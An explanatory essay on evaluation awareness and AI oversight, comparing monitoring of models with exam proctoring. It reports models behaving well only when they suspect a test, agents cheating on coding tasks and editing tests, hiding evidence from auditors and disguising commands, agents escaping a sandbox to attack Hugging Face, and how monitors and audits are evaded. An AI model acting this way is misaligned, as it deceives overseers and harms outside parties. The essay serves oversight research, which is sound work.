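Researchers can look in a model's activations for unspoken awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that such analysis found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal signs of awareness and written mentions of tests do not always rise and fall together. The two are connected, though, because pushing the activations of several open models towards a test-like pattern made the models mention tests more often.

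### Changing what the model believes

None of these measurements shows whether awareness affects behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly acting against their developers' wishes. Co-author Hobbhahn writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of this training at least doubled evaluation awareness, so better test results might have come partly from models noticing the tests. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers deleted passages about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none.

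Awareness therefore explains some of the good behaviour in those tests. Hobbhahn says it did not explain all of it, but adds that a model may still recognise a test after someone deletes the written passage. So the experiment may understate the effect of awareness, and it can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

The researchers had also removed examples that mentioned tests from an early stage of training, but awareness still rose. Hobbhahn takes this as a sign that awareness will emerge wherever developers train models with reinforcement learning.

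Anthropic suppressed activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as we would expect if awareness of being tested had been restraining it. Hobbhahn cautions that cause and effect are still not settled. Strong interference with activations can also make a model less capable overall, which might look like misbehaviour.

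Adding a sentence to the prompt is simpler, but the wording matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that signals awareness with a marker in its output. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but saying that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can test a deployed model too.

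### Claude Mythos 5.2

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) covers the tests that the institute runs on models before their release. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility and reject it, so Mythos 5.2 may have concluded that it was being evaluated in fewer runs.

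Anthropic's own report on the model gives a lower figure for a stricter measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) states that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, the report gives little information about whether these choices improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

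*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model. The task was designed to tempt the model to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

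If these numbers held generally, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of about five. But peralice tried the line on only one task and calls the work very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the model may have responded more to the hint than to being told it was in a test.

### When awareness makes behaviour worse

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what a test was measuring.

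Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured improved their results substantially, and giving them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. For example, a model that is told a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary use.

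Models can also misbehave seriously while believing that nothing is real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

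A model's stated belief that the situation is simulated is therefore a poor excuse for its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model expresses that belief in its reasoning.

Recognising a capability test can inflate a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and obtained the protected answers, so the score no longer measured search skill alone.

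### Recognising a test and behaving well because of it

A model that recognises every test may still behave the same way everywhere. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave the same whether or not it is being tested, according to cheema. The concern is a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, like students who are honest only because they believe the proctoring works.

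Test results alone may not tell the two apart. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, misbehaves at rate *t* when it does and at rate *u* when it doesn't. Its overall rate of misbehaviour in tests is

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Two hypothetical models each recognise 96% of their tests. The first misbehaves 2% of the time, whether or not it recognises a test. The second never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. Both therefore misbehave in 2% of tests. In real use, if neither model thinks it is being tested, the first would still misbehave 2% of the time, but the second would misbehave 50% of the time.

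Researchers could look for the difference in the 4% of runs where the model showed no sign of recognising a test. However, in some of those runs the model may have recognised the test without saying so. Those runs may also come from milder scenarios that would tempt any model less.

Better evidence would come from randomly varying the model's belief that it is being tested, while keeping the task the same and not revealing what the test rewards. Researchers would also need to check the model's activations to confirm that the belief had changed. If behaviour stayed the same, and matched behaviour on similar tasks in real use, awareness of being tested would matter much less.

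XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the UK AISI case, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

### Making tests more like real use

Researchers can respond by making tests more realistic, but accurate details do not always convince a model. Hobbhahn describes a test about a successor to one of OpenAI's o4-mini models. The model rejected "o4" and "o5" as nonexistent and responded that the next model had to be GPT-5, so the researchers had to rewrite the scenario to match these errors.

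Another approach is to reuse real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They compared GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in real use, in these simulations and in traditional tests. The last row of the table covers any reasoning about how someone grades or oversees the model.

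| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

By every measure, the simulations were much closer to real use than to traditional tests. The measures can also differ widely, as the last column shows. GPT-5.2 could identify every reward-hacking test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them.

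The simulations also predicted behaviour after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But when GPT-5.4's rates changed little, assuming no change often worked better. The worst forecast was of how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

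Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use outside services. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the responses of these tools. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and other records, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. When the imitating model lacked that access, the judging model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

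Researchers can also study real use instead of running tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. This approach avoids artificial scenarios, but researchers find the misbehaviour only after it has happened to someone, and only if their monitor can detect it.

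Reused conversations are also unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure. So developers still need tests built around extreme situations, and GPT-5.2 recognised almost every scheming test of that kind when asked.

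## Which findings apply to AI oversight and where the comparison fails

A finding about students applies to AI models only if whatever caused it also exists in the models. For example, many students stop copying because they fear expulsion. Nobody can expel an AI model, so an exam experiment whose result depends on this fear is a poor guide to models unless something else affects them in the same way.

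The closest research compares AI models with offenders in general, not with exam cheats. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested theories from criminology on AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, adapted Becker's economic model of crime to agents that can hide evidence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) covers measures against human collusion that might also work on groups of AI agents. The table applies similar reasoning to student cheating.

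| Finding about students | Likely cause | Does it apply to AI models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer detected cases do not prove less cheating | Overseers count only what they detect | Yes | No monitor catches everything |
| Detectors need tests on cases whose truth is known | Missed cheating leaves no record | Yes | Missed misbehaviour leaves no flag |
| Watching some methods favours the others | The others carry less risk | Yes, if flags affect rewards or the model expects a check | Hidden misbehaviour can earn more than honest work |
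| False alarms change how honest students write | Students fear an accusation | Yes, if flags reduce reward | Training penalises wrongly flagged work too |
| Changing the task can prevent cheating | Cheating no longer pays | Yes | A repaired test no longer rewards a hack |
| Explaining the rules reduces plagiarism | Some students don't know the rules | Yes, in one set of coding tasks | Some models put the score first when instructions conflict |
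| Students under-report their own cheating | Students don't want to admit it | The conclusion does, but not the cause | Models' stated choices can differ from their actions without any fear of admitting it |
| Belief in surveillance deters cheating | Students fear punishment | Partly | The effect varies by model and can include concealment |
| Honesty declarations can increase cheating | They may suggest that other students cheat | Doubtful | A model has no classmates |
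| Companies sell tools that hide cheating | Students pay for them | Mostly not | Agents can share methods, but they are not a market |

### Findings that carry over

The problem with counting detected cases is arithmetical, so it affects every overseer. Gans and Holden cite a 2008 model by Langlais in which tougher enforcement can produce fewer arrests even as crime rises. A rise in cases is just as ambiguous. Reported misconduct at Ohio State University rose by 57% between 2014 and 2018, according to The Conversation's *College cheating crisis started long before AI chatbots*. Most cases go unreported, so students may have cheated more or staff may have reported more of the cheating.

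*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows that a reassuring result from a deception detector can mislead AI developers. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published runs that trained coding models under a penalty from a probe meant to detect deception. The models earned reward by passing one visible test, while the researchers held back further tests. In 119 runs the finished model had a low probe score, which a developer might take as a sign of honesty. But in 75 of those runs, the share of solutions that passed the visible test was more than 10 percentage points higher than the share that passed every test. This gap shows that a low score did not guarantee working code, though it does not prove that the models cheated deliberately.

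Hochberg's analysis also suggests that penalties do not always lead to hidden misbehaviour. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 comparable runs without a penalty, but in 13 of the 90 runs with the largest penalty.

Hochberg's mathematical model suggests that a penalty is more likely to work when the AI can solve the task honestly. Suppose that solving a task, or appearing to, earns 1 point. The effort of honest work subtracts 0.4 points, and that of hidden cheating subtracts 0.1. The monitor catches all open cheating and 60% of hidden cheating, and a caught cheat earns nothing. On a task the AI can solve, honest work nets 0.6 points and hidden cheating 0.3 on average, so training favours honest work. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so training favours hidden cheating unless the monitor catches at least 90% of it. A student with nothing to hand in the night before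 a deadline faces similar incentives.

Developers can change these incentives without watching more closely. If they repair the faulty test, a model gains nothing by cheating, just as shared answers became useless once Indonesian students had different questions. They can also reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible. In Hochberg's simulations of a single neural network, this reward often failed when it was introduced together with the penalty, but it nearly always worked when training included it from the start.

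To tell whether a penalty has removed cheating or hidden it, developers need a measurement that the penalty has not affected. In the exam-room experiments, answer sheets provided this measurement. Hochberg proposes a second monitor that developers never use in training or in choosing which version to release. Suppose 10% of runs contain hidden cheating. If the training monitor catches 10% of those runs and the second monitor catches 60%, they would flag 1% and 6% of all runs. If the cheating had stopped, neither would flag any runs, assuming no false alarms.

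This comparison works only if developers have tested both monitors on known cases. Even then, it can miss cheating, because whatever hides the cheating from the first monitor may also hide it from the second, and the two will then agree.

False alarms can change a model's honest behaviour through training, much as worry about text matching led some students to add needless footnotes. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts in which the model writes that a test looks faulty, and 1% of honest attempts without such a comment. If every flag lowers the reward, training makes these comments rarer, even though developers would want to read them. A false alarm that only leads a person to read the transcript has no such effect. Students, by contrast, may change how they write because they have heard that software wrongly accused someone else.

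In an experiment that parallels Dee and Jacob's plagiarism tutorial, Ozer and Nti gave agents 20 small coding tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated, while five models from other companies cheated in 65% to 100% of runs.

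Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction that the specification took priority and that the models could report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Some apparent cheating therefore came from instructions that left the priority between goals unclear. But the new instruction addressed the exact conflict the researchers had created, and developers can't foresee every conflict.

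The experiment also compared models' answers with their behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 86% of its coding runs, so self-reports are weak evidence for models too. Students may deny cheating because they are ashamed or afraid, but as Ozer and Nti point out, a model answering a hypothetical question has no cheating to conceal. List experiments, which protect respondents from exposure, would therefore not solve the problem.

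### Warnings, declarations and evasion tools

Warning agents that they will be monitored has much less consistent effects. In half of the original runs, Ozer and Nti told the agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without this warning and 75% with it. Kimi K3's rate fell from 95% to 43%. The rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus barely changed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, with or without the warning. Across the five models in the original plan, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

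The warning did change the models' reasoning. DeepSeek considered detection in 53% of the runs in which it cheated, up from 18%. In its reasoning during one run, Qwen anticipated the auditor and prepared a justification for editing the test. Believing that they may be caught therefore deters some models from cheating. Hobbhahn's account of inserting and deleting thoughts about being tested also suggests this, but a developer can't assume that a warning will work on another model.

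An incident at OpenAI shows how expecting a check can also lead to concealment. In July 2026 the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Gans and Holden, many of the agents already had the answers by unauthorised means but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained them. They looked for ways to defeat this check, which OpenAI's grader did not actually perform.

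Hochberg reports that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. No one has shown that earlier penalties trained them to do this. In a forum essay about the incident, Adrianne LaNeave argues that overseers need to know which rules a model thinks exist, as well as which ones do. LaNeave suggests telling agents exactly what the evaluator can see and what it penalises. If the agents then hid evidence less often, their earlier concealment would have been partly due to mistaken beliefs about the evaluator.

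The incident also suggests that bluffing about what monitoring can detect is risky. Webcam software can deter students until they learn how little it detects. The July agents read the benchmark's paper and code to work out how it scored them, so a capable agent may be able to discover such a bluff before it acts.

Honesty declarations are an even weaker guide to AI oversight. In the exam-room experiment where signing one doubled copying, the researchers thought the request had made students doubt each other's honesty. That explanation doesn't apply to a model working alone, which has no classmates to doubt. For a model, a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" is simply another instruction. In *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating by AI agents, reminders could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more when told to submit its own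 work.

Colleges have also become less willing to rely on trust alone. According to the Mississippi Free Press, Princeton recently ended its 133-year ban on proctoring exams, citing AI use among its concerns. This supports closer supervision of students, but it doesn't show whether a pledge would work on a model.

Students can buy essays and rewriting tools, and competition between sellers makes these cheaper and better. AI models don't buy from that market, and the nearest equivalent may be agents that pass methods to each other. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hochberg also recommends that public incident reports omit details about monitors that could help models evade them, since models can learn from published text without anyone selling it.

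### How training differs from a student's choice

A student who hears about a new detector can weigh the risk and decide to stop cheating, carry on or hide it. Training changes a model whether or not the model considers the risk. Hochberg compares this with natural selection but notes that mutations occur without regard to what selection favours, whereas training pushes a model's behaviour towards higher reward. A penalty can therefore help to create concealment as well as spread it.

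Models in use can also act on what they expect to happen, as the July agents did. So developers have to consider two causes of concealment, while a university usually faces one. Removing penalties from training eliminates the first cause, but it doesn't stop a model from hiding what it does because it expects a check.

Developers can set larger penalties than universities, because they can subtract any number of points in training, while a university can do little worse than expel a student. Suppose a violation gains an agent 10 points and overseers audit 1% of its work. If every audit of a violation reveals it, a penalty above 1,000 points means the agent scores higher on average by being honest. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every kind of agent in their model when penalties can be this large, evidence survives attempts to hide it, and agents can't learn beforehand what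 the overseers will audit.

Now suppose that the agent can erase all evidence by giving up 2 points. The violation is still worth 8 points, no matter how often overseers audit or how large the penalty is. Better records would help more than further audits. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing makes the agents who still commit violations hide more, so the chance of catching one of them can fall.

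Their agents understand the rules and choose whatever benefits them most, which may not describe real AI models. In particular, a threat in a prompt may not affect what a model prefers to do.

### What overseers can do with a model but not with a student

Researchers can test a model repeatedly without it remembering earlier tests, which they cannot do with a student. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found that signs of AI use disappeared under proctoring, but a student who took the same assessment with and without proctoring would remember the first attempt. Researchers can give a model the same task twice, changing only one sentence about an auditor. They can also repeat a suspicious run many times to see whether the behaviour was an accident.

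*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends such replays for groups of agents. Overseers could block some messages between agents and check whether the agents still coordinate, or separate a few agents for testing. The paper also recommends random audits, because agents that can predict when they will be checked may behave well only at those times.

Overseers can also control a model's surroundings more completely than proctors can control an exam hall. They can choose its tools, cut off its network access and store records of its actions where it can't reach them. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the agents worked without a network connection, and the researchers recorded every action from outside the agents' environment. In practice, though, developers often give agents more freedom because the work requires it, and the July agents escaped an environment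 meant to contain them.

Researchers can inspect a model's activations and often its chain of thought, whereas nobody can read a student's mind. These advantages may not last. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess five sources of evidence: behaviour, chain of thought, activations and other internal processes, the way models store memories, and training for honesty. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. The later tests by Taylor and colleagues also suggest this.

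If a model detects that a rerun is a test, even a thousand reruns may give a poor estimate of its behaviour in real use, although they will measure its behaviour in tests very precisely.

### What makes models harder to oversee

Students in an exam hall differ in ability, habits and scruples, so few of them will cheat in the same way at the same moment. But a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and if a particular kind of task leads that model to misbehave, many copies may do so at once.

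An AI monitor can share the blind spots of the model it oversees. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Hochberg warns that a monitor built from the model it oversees may miss misbehaviour that the model itself does not recognise.

Teachers also usually know more about the subject than their students, which helps them notice an essay that seems too advanced for the student who submitted it. A capable model may instead know more than its evaluator. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator can draw could imitate a weaker model exactly, so the evaluator could not distinguish the two by their behaviour. Harder questions would change the model's responses, but not which differences the evaluator can notice.

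The proof shows that perfect concealment is possible but does not show that any current model achieves it. It also covers only behaviour, so a model's activations might still reveal the difference. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, considers current models relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers and notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence.

The stakes also differ. A student who cheats in one exam gains a grade and perhaps a qualification, but one undetected action by an AI agent in financial services or critical national infrastructure could do more damage than thousands of undeserved grades. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions both as possible settings and points out that an agent's potential harm grows with its access and with the importance of its task.

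### When violations are rare

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 violations and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent actions, which is 9,999. Of its 10,094 flags, fewer than 1% are correct:

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

The same detector would perform much better on essays. If 100,000 of 1,000,000 essays were dishonest, it would flag 95,000 of those and 9,000 honest ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. Far fewer of its flags on the agents' actions would be correct, because violations there are a thousand times rarer. At five minutes per flag, staff would need about 840 hours to find the 95 violations among the flagged actions.

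A university that catches 95 of every 100 cheats has an unusually good detector. At the same rate, a company whose agents make 100 attempts to break into other systems would miss about five of them, and even one that gets through could lead to disaster. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of escaping notice, the chance of catching all 100 is about 0.6%.

Adding a second monitor with the same accuracy reduces either missed misbehavior or false alarms but increases the other. The table shows the average results by how developers combine the two monitors and whether the monitors' mistakes are related.

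| Monitoring arrangement | Correct flags | False flags | Missed violations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Two unrelated monitors, flag only if both do | 90 | 100 | 10 | 47% |
| Two unrelated monitors, flag if either does | 99.75 | 19,898 | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| Two monitors that make the same mistakes | 95 | 9,999 | 5 | 0.9% |

Acting only when two monitors agree saves staff time but doubles the missed violations, while acting on either monitor's flag catches almost everything but doubles the false alarms. Two monitors that miss the same violations are no better than one. OpenAI sends what its probes flag through several more layers of automated review, which can remove many false flags. Later layers can't catch a violation that the first one missed unless they also check a sample of unflagged work.

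The example treats each action separately, which can make monitoring look worse than it is, because an attack may require many steps. If an agent needs five suspicious actions and a monitor has an independent 50% chance of detecting each, it will detect at least one about 97% of the time. But overseers can stop the attack only if they respond before the last step.

### The case for heavier monitoring

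The best argument for watching models more closely is that developers can't yet guarantee their models will behave as intended, as UK AISI points out, and that for now many models leave evidence when they misbehave. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review its actions three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours later. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

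O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not gain capability by making models harder to scrutinise, because it is harder to hold anyone responsible for the damage a model causes if nobody can find out what it did and why.

Developers can monitor models more closely without putting more pressure on them to hide misbehavior. For example, Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

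Even if flags never affect an agent's reward, choosing which version to release based on its flags brings back some of the pressure to conceal cheating, and an agent that expects an audit may still hide evidence. More monitoring also means more false alarms, and a reviewer tired of them may dismiss a genuine warning.

These objections are strongest against using flags as a target and much weaker against keeping better records. Rein argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as critical to security, since records help only if an agent can't alter them. The July incident supports this because agents tried to change some records, though OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders or monitors use.

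### The case for limiting opportunities and training good behaviour

Some of the most striking improvements did not require catching more cheats. Indonesian schools made shared answers useless, and a short instruction ended cheating in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks. The two Claude models in the same experiment never cheated in 240 runs, whether or not they were warned about an auditor. In Hochberg's model, penalising cheating often favours concealment, but removing the reward for it never does.

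Gans and Holden's analysis of the July incident strengthens this case. Agents that gave up on an impossible task received no credit, and if a check had caught them cheating, they could have lost only the credit for that task, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than stopping. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is now expanding its graders to reward agents that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. Rewarding these honest alternatives should reduce the incentive to cheat even where agents are not monitored.

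Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, replies that people can't contain what they can't see. The July agents escaped by exploiting software flaws that nobody had known about, so a developer would have been wrong to trust the test environment. Repairing the tests also depends on detection. Hochberg notes that developers mostly repair the flaws their monitors reveal, which could leave only the flaws that monitors miss.

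Good behaviour in one experiment is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of its 120 runs on Ozer and Nti's coding tasks but in 11.2% of cases on *CheatBench*, so a developer who tested it only on the coding tasks would have missed the cheating. Its rate was still the lowest among the nine agents tested on *CheatBench*, compared with 77.9% for Grok 4.7, so training may well make a large difference.

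*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. If so, developers could have better-behaved models but less evidence that they behave well. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies to test whether monitors cover every internal use, would detect a serious breach and can be trusted. Their first pilot is with OpenAI.
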